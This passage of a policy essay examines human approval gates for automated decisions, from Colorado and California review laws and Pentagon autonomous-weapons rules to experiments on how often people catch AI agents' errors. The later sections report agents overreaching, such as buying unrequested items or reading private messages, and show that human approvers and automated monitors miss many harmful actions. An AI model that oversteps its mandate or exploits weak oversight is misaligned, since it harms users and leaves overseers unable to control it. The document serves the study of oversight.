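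The state's Department of Law then drafted detailed rules. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes the October version, which protected reviewers from steering and retaliation and gave companies 45 days to finish a review. An automated decision system could not perform the review, but other software could summarise and organise the evidence. That exception is a concern because an AI agent that chooses which few pages of a file the reviewer reads can determine the outcome without recommending anything.

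Businesses objected to several parts of the August draft. It required a reviewer independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, replied that competence and authority mattered more than organisational separation. Someone who reconsiders their own decision, or their manager's, has an obvious reason to confirm it, although a small firm may have only one person who understands its lending. SIFMA also opposed a duty, described by the law firm Seyfarth, to suspend the adverse outcome where possible during the review. Without a suspension, a 45-day review could come too late for a person facing eviction.

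The right's biggest weakness is that it applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The department's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, limit this exception. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), relevant factors include the harm to the consumer, the cost of review and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence, but it could still cut its reviewing staff and then cite the shortage. The October draft went further where someone had lost a basic need such as food or shelter. It presumed that review was reasonable if the denial was severe and irreversible, unless the company could show that review was impossible or could not change the result.

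People who receive a sham review can't sue under the act, because it creates no new private right of action. The attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). His department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce finds that phrase too vague to plan around (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

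The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later because Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has sued to block the act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes a court order that gives xAI 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an injunction. The attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The act also would not help a household that the imaginary water agency disconnected, because the department considers state and local governments exempt. Mondaq notes this exemption, although the statute lists "essential government services" among the decisions it covers.

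### Discipline and dismissal in California

California lawmakers have passed two bills called the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, on 13 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. He signed the second, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) confuses the two, presenting Newsom's objections to SB 7 as objections to SB 947.

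Newsom vetoed SB 7, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He objected to making businesses send notices about even harmless tools, and wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked. SB 7 would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected contractors as well as employees. SB 947 covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). A scheduling agent that stopped offering someone shifts might therefore fall outside SB 947, although the worker would lose the same pay as if they had been dismissed.

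From 1 July 2027, an employer in California may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can't use the output if it can't be corroborated or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the phrase.

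An employer that wants to avoid the review will say the score was only one factor among several. An earlier version of SB 947 made that argument harder to make. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, that version of the bill required an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used an output to assist in the decision.

The change from investigating to corroborating also matters because a manager can corroborate a decision with the same faulty data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system ranks a packer last because her scanner keeps failing. The scan log has the same missing scans, so it supports the ranking and counts as corroboration under the law. A duty to investigate would make the manager more likely to interview the packer, who would probably mention the scanner within a minute.

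### Which design is hardest to evade

Suppose a lender's software rejects 300,000 applications, and employees confirm the rejections at the speed reported at Cigna.

Under a rule modelled on SB 1120, each rejection would be unlawful unless a qualified employee had considered the applicant's file. The lender's computer records would show that nobody could have done so in 1.2 seconds. The lender could have its staff spend 30 seconds on each file and give them summaries written by an AI agent, but it would still have to explain how they had considered the required material in that time.

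Under Article 22, the employees' clicks would probably count as a token gesture, so the decisions would be solely automated. The lender could then argue that automation was necessary for the loan contracts. If that argument succeeded, the lender would have to provide human intervention only to applicants who asked for it, much as in Colorado.

In Colorado, the rapid confirmations would not break the review rule, because no human has to take part until someone asks. ProPublica reported that Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, the lender would have to do 15,000 reviews, which would take 750 hours at three minutes each, compared with 15,000 hours for all the rejections. The lender would have time to do them properly, but 285,000 people would be refused without anyone looking at their applications.

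That may be acceptable if the people with the strongest cases are the ones who ask. Some of them will ask, because an applicant who knows the lender has the wrong income on file has good reason to complain. But people who are ill, short of time or unsure of the language may not ask, however strong their case. They also can't easily recognise an error in a score they have never seen.

Of these designs, SB 1120's makes it hardest for an operator to comply without a real review, because it covers every refusal, specifies the reviewer's qualifications and the evidence to be considered, and gives the treating doctor someone to call. It is also the most expensive, so it suits decisions where a wrong refusal does serious harm, such as denying surgery. For a disputed $40 fee, Colorado's review on request is a better use of people's time.

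SB 1120 would be stronger if it borrowed Colorado's rule against defaulting to the system's output, but regulators would need a way to detect defaulting. Participants at Colorado's October hearing disagreed about whether to judge a review by its quality or by whether it changed the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). A low reversal rate is weak evidence of defaulting by itself, because the software may be accurate. A regulator could randomly sample refusals, have independent experts decide them afresh, and check whether the operator's reviewers had caught the same mistakes the experts found.

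## Senior officials' sign-off on lethal force and nuclear weapons

A missile strike can't be reversed the way a lender's mistaken refusal can, so a gate on weapons has to come before the action. It can come at two points. Suppose the US Navy wants an uncrewed boat that finds and sinks enemy vessels by itself. Officials in Washington might have to approve the design before anyone builds or fields it. Years later, a commander might have to approve sending the boat into a particular strait or firing at a particular ship. When the officials approved the design, they would not have known the conditions at the time of the strike, such as whether fishing boats were nearby.

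American rules are much more detailed about how to approve a type of weapon than about who must approve each use of force.

### The Pentagon's senior review

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense policy. The department issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and last updated it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

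Before formal development of an autonomous weapon can start, three officials have to approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a further approval before the weapon goes into operation, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Officials can stop a bad idea at the early approval, before the department has spent much on it, and can consider test results at the later one.

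The review generally does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised systems that defend a base or ship from sudden attack by shooting at objects rather than people. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has since said little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

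In its best-known phrase, the directive requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who studies the strait and launches the navy's boat has exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the ships it goes on to attack.

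The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that operators need training in the limits of the weapon's autonomy, and controls that they can readily understand.

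The word "appropriate" sensibly lets the standard vary with the danger, since shooting down a rocket needs less thought than attacking a house. But the department has never clearly defined the term, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the updated directive for leaving key terms ambiguous. A commander accused of exercising too little judgment could reply that the level was appropriate in the circumstances, and an investigator would have no agreed measure for checking that claim.

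### Why a directive binds less firmly than a statute

A directive is an instruction from the department's leaders to their own staff. Officers who ignore it risk discipline, but outsiders generally cannot enforce it in court. The leaders can also rewrite a directive themselves, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. The department had not published a new version by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays reporting by the *Washington Post*. None seems to have been published since, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

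The same article reports that at United Nations talks in Geneva that September, American and Russian negotiators successfully pushed to remove several provisions from a draft agreement on autonomous weapons. One would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before anyone struck them. The American opposition suggests that the rewritten directive is unlikely to contain such a gate on each attack.

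Some of the department's rules on AI are even weaker. A 2021 memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the audit's director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the document was a memo, not a department instruction. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

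The legal status of these rules has mattered more since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If vendors may insist only on legality, the department can at any time drop a safeguard that exists only in a directive.

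### Waivers and the duty to report them

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". There is good reason for this power, because if a new kind of drone starts hitting American bases, troops may need a countermeasure before the department can collect six signatures. But the department that wants the weapon also decides whether the need is urgent.

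Congress has not changed this power but requires the department to report on it. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice to the defence committees within 30 days of each waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

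These duties are legally binding, but they only require the department to inform Congress. The waiver takes effect whether or not Congress objects, and the weapon may have been in use for four weeks before the notice arrives. Section 1061 also does not require the department to send another notice if the waiver outlasts its expected duration, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close.

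Some federal waivers are much looser. The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that a rule with "its own off switch" is no rule at all. He objected that the waivers never expire, that no one independent reviews them, and that Congress and the public aren't notified.

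The fiscal 2026 defence act already contains a narrower kind of waiver. The act bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, and allows waivers only case by case and for listed purposes, such as research or counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress could similarly require each waiver for autonomous weapons to name one weapon, one region and an end date.

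### The bills of 2026

Several Democratic senators proposed statutory gates in 2026. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act regulates the attack itself and would bar AI from using lethal force without human input. Most of the others begin by regulating the weapon or the software. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 on 2 June, and Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026, or HALO Act, on 8 June. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee added its own rules to its draft of the annual defence act.

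| | What needs approval | Who approves | Waiver | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Developing and fielding an autonomous weapon | Three senior officials at each stage | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | Internal discipline |
| Gillibrand's bill | Deploying a "high-consequence" AI application | One official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman | None for the approval | No penalty |
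| HALO Act | Developing and fielding a weapon that uses AI for targeting; a commander also controls its use | Three senior officials at each stage | None, but many exemptions | Secretary must stop using weapons that fail a review |
| Senate committee's text | The directive's review, written into statute | The directive's officials | Not addressed | Central record of failures and near misses |

Under Gillibrand's bill, officials approve an application as a whole rather than each action it takes. Once an official has approved a targeting system for operations, officers can use it thousands of times without asking again. Approval requires, among other things, realistic testing, a legal review, a list of known failure modes and procedures for switching the system off. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, except for certain defensive and non-lethal ones. To field any other, the Pentagon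 would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years.

Of two neighbouring provisions in Gillibrand's bill, one states a policy and the other creates a duty. Under the first, it "shall be the policy of the Department" that AI may not substitute for accountable human judgment in decisions on the use of force. Under the second, the secretary "shall ensure" that each approved application has a clearly identified human decision-maker, or a chain of them. A breach of this duty would be much easier to prove than a failure to have a policy, because an inspector can ask for the decision-makers' names and find that there are none.

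The HALO Act would turn the directive's review into law and drop its waiver. A weapon would need a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings changed materially, which is useful for AI that developers keep updating. Schiff's bill would also require a "designated commander" to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. The commander would answer for each engagement or "class of engagements", so one decision could still cover many attacks.

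The bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that might be a four-star general thousands of miles away, who could approve only broad classes of attack. If a court read the definition as strictly as the Supreme Court read the wiretap law in *Giordano*, approval from a colonel on the scene might not count. A better rule would require approval from an officer of a stated minimum rank who knows the situation.

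The HALO Act has the strongest remedy of the proposals, but it is loosely drafted. The secretary would have to review weapons already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any he could not certify. The certificate covers the bill's rules on design, testing and prohibited uses but not its section on senior review, so a weapon that had never had a senior review could be certified. For a weapon that failed certification, the secretary would send Congress a plan that could include a justification for "continued use", which is hard to reconcile with an immediate stop.

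The Senate committee's text largely follows a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Operators would need a way to intervene, and the military would have to keep records of how each system selected its targets. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase that also appears in Senator Mark Kelly's proposal, described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Responsibility is a weaker requirement than approval, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without knowing about it beforehand.

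The committee did not mention the directive's waiver. Officials normally cannot waive a statute unless Congress lets them, so this omission ought to end the deputy secretary's waiver power. The department could argue that Congress had adopted the entire existing process, including the waiver. One sentence in the final text would prevent that dispute. The committee also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check these weapons, but Liang reports that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

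The House version is much shorter. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which must include procedures for identifying the commanders who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. It lets the Pentagon decide most of the rest.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin debate on its version of the defence act, short of the 60 votes needed, and has not returned to it. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff are negotiating a compromise. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with defence spending, and current government funding runs out on 11 December. Senators were still seeking changes on unrelated subjects in December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress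 to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If the act does not become law by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. Reed, who co-wrote the Senate's proposed rules, is in line to chair the committee.

### Nuclear weapons

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no other official has to agree. The officers who receive the order confirm that it is genuine and carry it out. The practical question for AI is whether people will keep performing those steps and checking the warnings that lead a president to give the order.

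In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The words "policy" and "should" make this a statement of intent. The provision does not forbid any particular system or require an official to certify anything, but members of Congress can cite it if the Pentagon proposes to automate a step in that process.

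The Senate committee's text would instead prohibit using AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets. The bill lists the same nuclear uses among the applications that a senior official can approve, but the ban has no exception, so an official should never be able to approve them.

The HALO Act bars the military from removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" matters because a ban limited to the launch decision would let software alone interpret the satellite and radar data used to warn a president of incoming missiles.

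In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Petrov was a useful check because he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites. A president with a few minutes and a single AI-written summary might have no independent reason to doubt it.

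### Threats that leave no time to approve

The Pentagon argues that some threats move too fast for a human to approve each response, and it usually cites hypersonic missiles. These fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres a second near the ground. If a ship's radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, the crew has about a minute before it hits. In that time, an officer would have to understand the alert, decide and give the order, and the interceptor would have to reach the missile. If 20 missiles arrived together, a rule requiring approval of each shot would effectively prevent the crew from defending the ship.

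The argument is convincing for this kind of defence because the target is a missile with nobody on board, and a commander can exercise judgment earlier, when switching the system on for a set area and period. The bills largely accept this. The HALO Act exempts certain defences when there is too little time for individual authorisation and nobody is likely to be killed or seriously hurt. One line of the exemption reads only "unmanned aircraft systems". This presumably means defences against drones, but the wording could also exempt the drones themselves.

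Gillibrand's exception is narrower. It covers supervised systems for "local defense", meaning defense of a defined area or a valuable asset such as a ship. A nationwide missile shield might not qualify, and the Pentagon would then need a joint resolution before fielding it. The time argument counts against the bill's wording in this case, although Congress could pass the resolution years before any missile attack.

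The argument does not apply to most attacks on buildings. Buildings do not move, so an officer usually has time to check them. When officers are short of time, it is often because of the number of targets and the pace of the campaign, both of which commanders can partly control.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help officers find and rank targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

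The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether software proposed the school as a target or what the person who approved the strike had seen.

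If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, the approving officer might have opened a target file with coordinates, an old image and a label identifying a military building. These details would all agree because they came from the same outdated record. The officer's signature would identify someone to hold responsible but add no information about the building, and a second officer reading the same file would add little more.

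The pace would add to the problem. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because several officers can work at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. But if a serious check took 30 minutes per target, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, and a commander would need about 42 officers, each working a 12-hour shift.

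A better gate would specify what the officer has to check. It could require an image less than a month old and a comparison with a list of schools and hospitals maintained by someone outside the targeting staff. Software could prevent a file from being sent for approval if either was missing.

The existing and proposed gates fit this case poorly. Maven helps people choose targets and is not a weapon, so the directive's senior review probably does not apply to it. The HALO Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. Gillibrand's bill comes closest because it covers AI that recommends targets. It requires, as far as technically feasible, that the decision-maker have the information needed to understand the basis for a recommendation. But an officer could understand why the software had recommended a building without knowing that the building was now a school.

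## How well human approvers catch errors

Most of the gates described so far depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. In 2022 Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly cannot do this. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The policies relied on officials to recognise and overrule bad recommendations, but the research he surveyed suggested that people do this unreliably. He thought the policies also did harm by making faulty software look safe to adopt and by shifting the blame to the officials who accepted its output. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight worked before they used an algorithm.

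Automation bias takes two forms: people follow a machine's wrong advice, and they miss problems that the machine fails to report. The blog article *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment on the second form. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while people without an aid missed 3%.

Green was writing about software that gives officials scores and recommendations. Three experiments from 2026 test people who supervise AI agents.

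### Experiments with planted errors

The simplest way to measure how many errors people catch is to plant known errors. The largest experiment of this kind appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

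The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. A duty engineer whose city could lose its water would probably check commands more carefully.

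Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a model that decides whether to block each action. The model blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused 15% of the commands the model blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (six of 116), so the commands the model missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the model alone.

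In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and better tools. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

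In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

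The catch rates of 14%, 39% and 60% come from very different tasks, so we can't tell from them what makes an approver good. How often errors occur probably matters. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. None of the experiments tested trained specialists guarding something they were responsible for, which is the situation most legal gates are meant for.

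### What users of coding agents approve

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than any experiment, but they can't show how many bad actions got through, because nobody has labeled the bad ones. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

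Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

People also approve less and interrupt more as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

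That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works better for programming, where users can often undo a mistake, than for a valve that closes in seconds.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied a more formal kind of approval on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI agents submit changes there, and a human reviewer can approve them, comment on them or send them back. The study covered 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first tenth of their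 reviews and the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

Approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents were improving during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. Yu and colleagues think habit is the likelier cause, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. This pattern suggests habit, although better code would also attract fewer comments.

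In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so most of these users no longer have to approve each action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, it found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those checked automatically. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

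### One bad action in a thousand

An approval rate of 97% may be too low, even though it sounds careless. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of all actions.

A good but imperfect approver might catch 80% of bad actions and wrongly stop 2% of good ones. If 100 out of 100,000 actions were bad, this approver would stop 80 of them, along with 1,998 of the 99,900 good actions. About 4% of the stops (80 of 2,078) would be correct.

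If a share *b* of actions is bad, and an approver stops a share *c* of the bad actions and a share *w* of the good ones, the share of stops that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*). Yan's participants stopped about 60% of bad actions and about 6% of good ones. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were bad, only about 1% of stops would be correct.

An approver facing these odds gradually learns to stop fewer requests. Suppose the water agency's duty engineer reviews 40 requests a day, or 1,000 in 25 days. The engineer stops about 20 good requests in that time, and each stop causes a delay and perhaps a complaint from the operations manager. Only one of the 1,000 requests is bad, so almost every stop turns out to be a mistake.

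Suppose the engineer responds by becoming more reluctant to stop requests, so that wrong stops fall to 0.2% of good requests and catches fall to 40% of bad ones. The share of stops that are right rises from 4% to 17%. A manager who looked only at the stops would see an improvement, although 60% of bad requests now get through. Overall accuracy is an even worse measure, because someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and the careful approver only 98%.

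Attention also fades when nobody complains. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in 1948, in which people watched a clock-like dial for rare irregular movements. Their detection rate fell steeply within the first half-hour.

A gate can be worth having even if most of its stops are wrong. The careful approver makes about 25 wrong stops for every bad action caught. That trade-off is good if a wrong stop causes a ten-minute delay and a catch keeps a clinic's water running, but it would be terrible if the gate covered pump speeds. The best way to raise the share of right stops is to gate a more dangerous set of actions. If one gated request in 20 were bad, the same approver would be right in 68% of stops and would regularly see why the job exists.

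### The approver as a liability sponge

After an accident, an investigator will find the engineer's signature on the one bad request and may not ask about the other 999. Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden University, argues that this kind of arrangement sets people up for failure. According to the university's summary of her argument, *Human in the loop* (2026), civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them. Critics call a person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

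Blaming the engineer is unfair and can also lead to more errors. If the agency's inquiry concludes that the engineer was careless, the agency can discipline the engineer and keep the same agent, workload and uninformative approval screen. The next engineer will then miss the next bad request. Fink also warns that organisations may use human approval as an excuse to relax other safeguards.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour shift. Under EU data protection law, the organisation behind the agent remains accountable for what that reviewer approves, and the book treats such approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviewed the agent's actions.

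A vendor may gain more from the signature. California's statute on AI defences lets a vendor blame other people but probably not the AI agent, so a human approver gives the vendor one more person to blame. Even if the agency pays the damages, the engineer could lose their job and reputation.

The EU AI Act may add to the problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, although the bias arises at the deployer, which assigns the overseers. A vendor might try to meet its duty with a warning in the manual, while the agency decides how many requests each engineer gets. Warnings alone seem to do little. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects.

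Fink's argument does not excuse every approver. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, knows that nobody has checked them. Approvers should be judged by whether a competent person with the same time, information and authority would have caught the error. If the agency's engineers had missed 60% of similar errors it planted earlier, it could hardly call the engineer careless for missing a real one.

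Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that approving an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of having one, and that reviewing broad patterns may reveal harm too late. They think the person who deploys the agent should instead set its rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask. In their view, the deployer must then answer for what happens, even without being at fault, because the deployer had the chance to take precautions. This is a claim about moral responsibility, but it resembles the invented rule for the water agency, which fines the agency rather than the engineer.

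### Evidence for better approval

Defenders of human approval can reply that these experiments mostly show it at its worst. Approvers might do much better if requests were rare and timely, if they knew enough to judge each request, and if someone regularly tested them with planted errors. The evidence for each remedy is mixed.

The fall from 17% to 5% as Anthropic's testers went through their prompts gives some support to the idea that people review rare requests more carefully. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently pay more attention to plans, which are rarer and larger decisions. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

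Yan's experiment is less encouraging. For one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for people to review. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed all 18 requests. People in the first group spent an average of only about two minutes handling requests, so fatigue may not have had time to develop. Removing requests probably helps most in a long shift, and it also raises the share of the remaining requests that are bad.

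A third group in the experiment did something close to what Baum and colleagues recommend. Before the day began, these participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Overall, the group blocked about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel protected. Professionals writing rules for a water network might be firmer, but a legislature shouldn't assume that advance rules will settle the difficult cases.

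Approvers who know the subject catch more errors, but they still miss many. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This supports gates that require an expert in the subject, such as a doctor for medical refusals, over gates that require only training in the software. However, the study included only seven advanced programmers.

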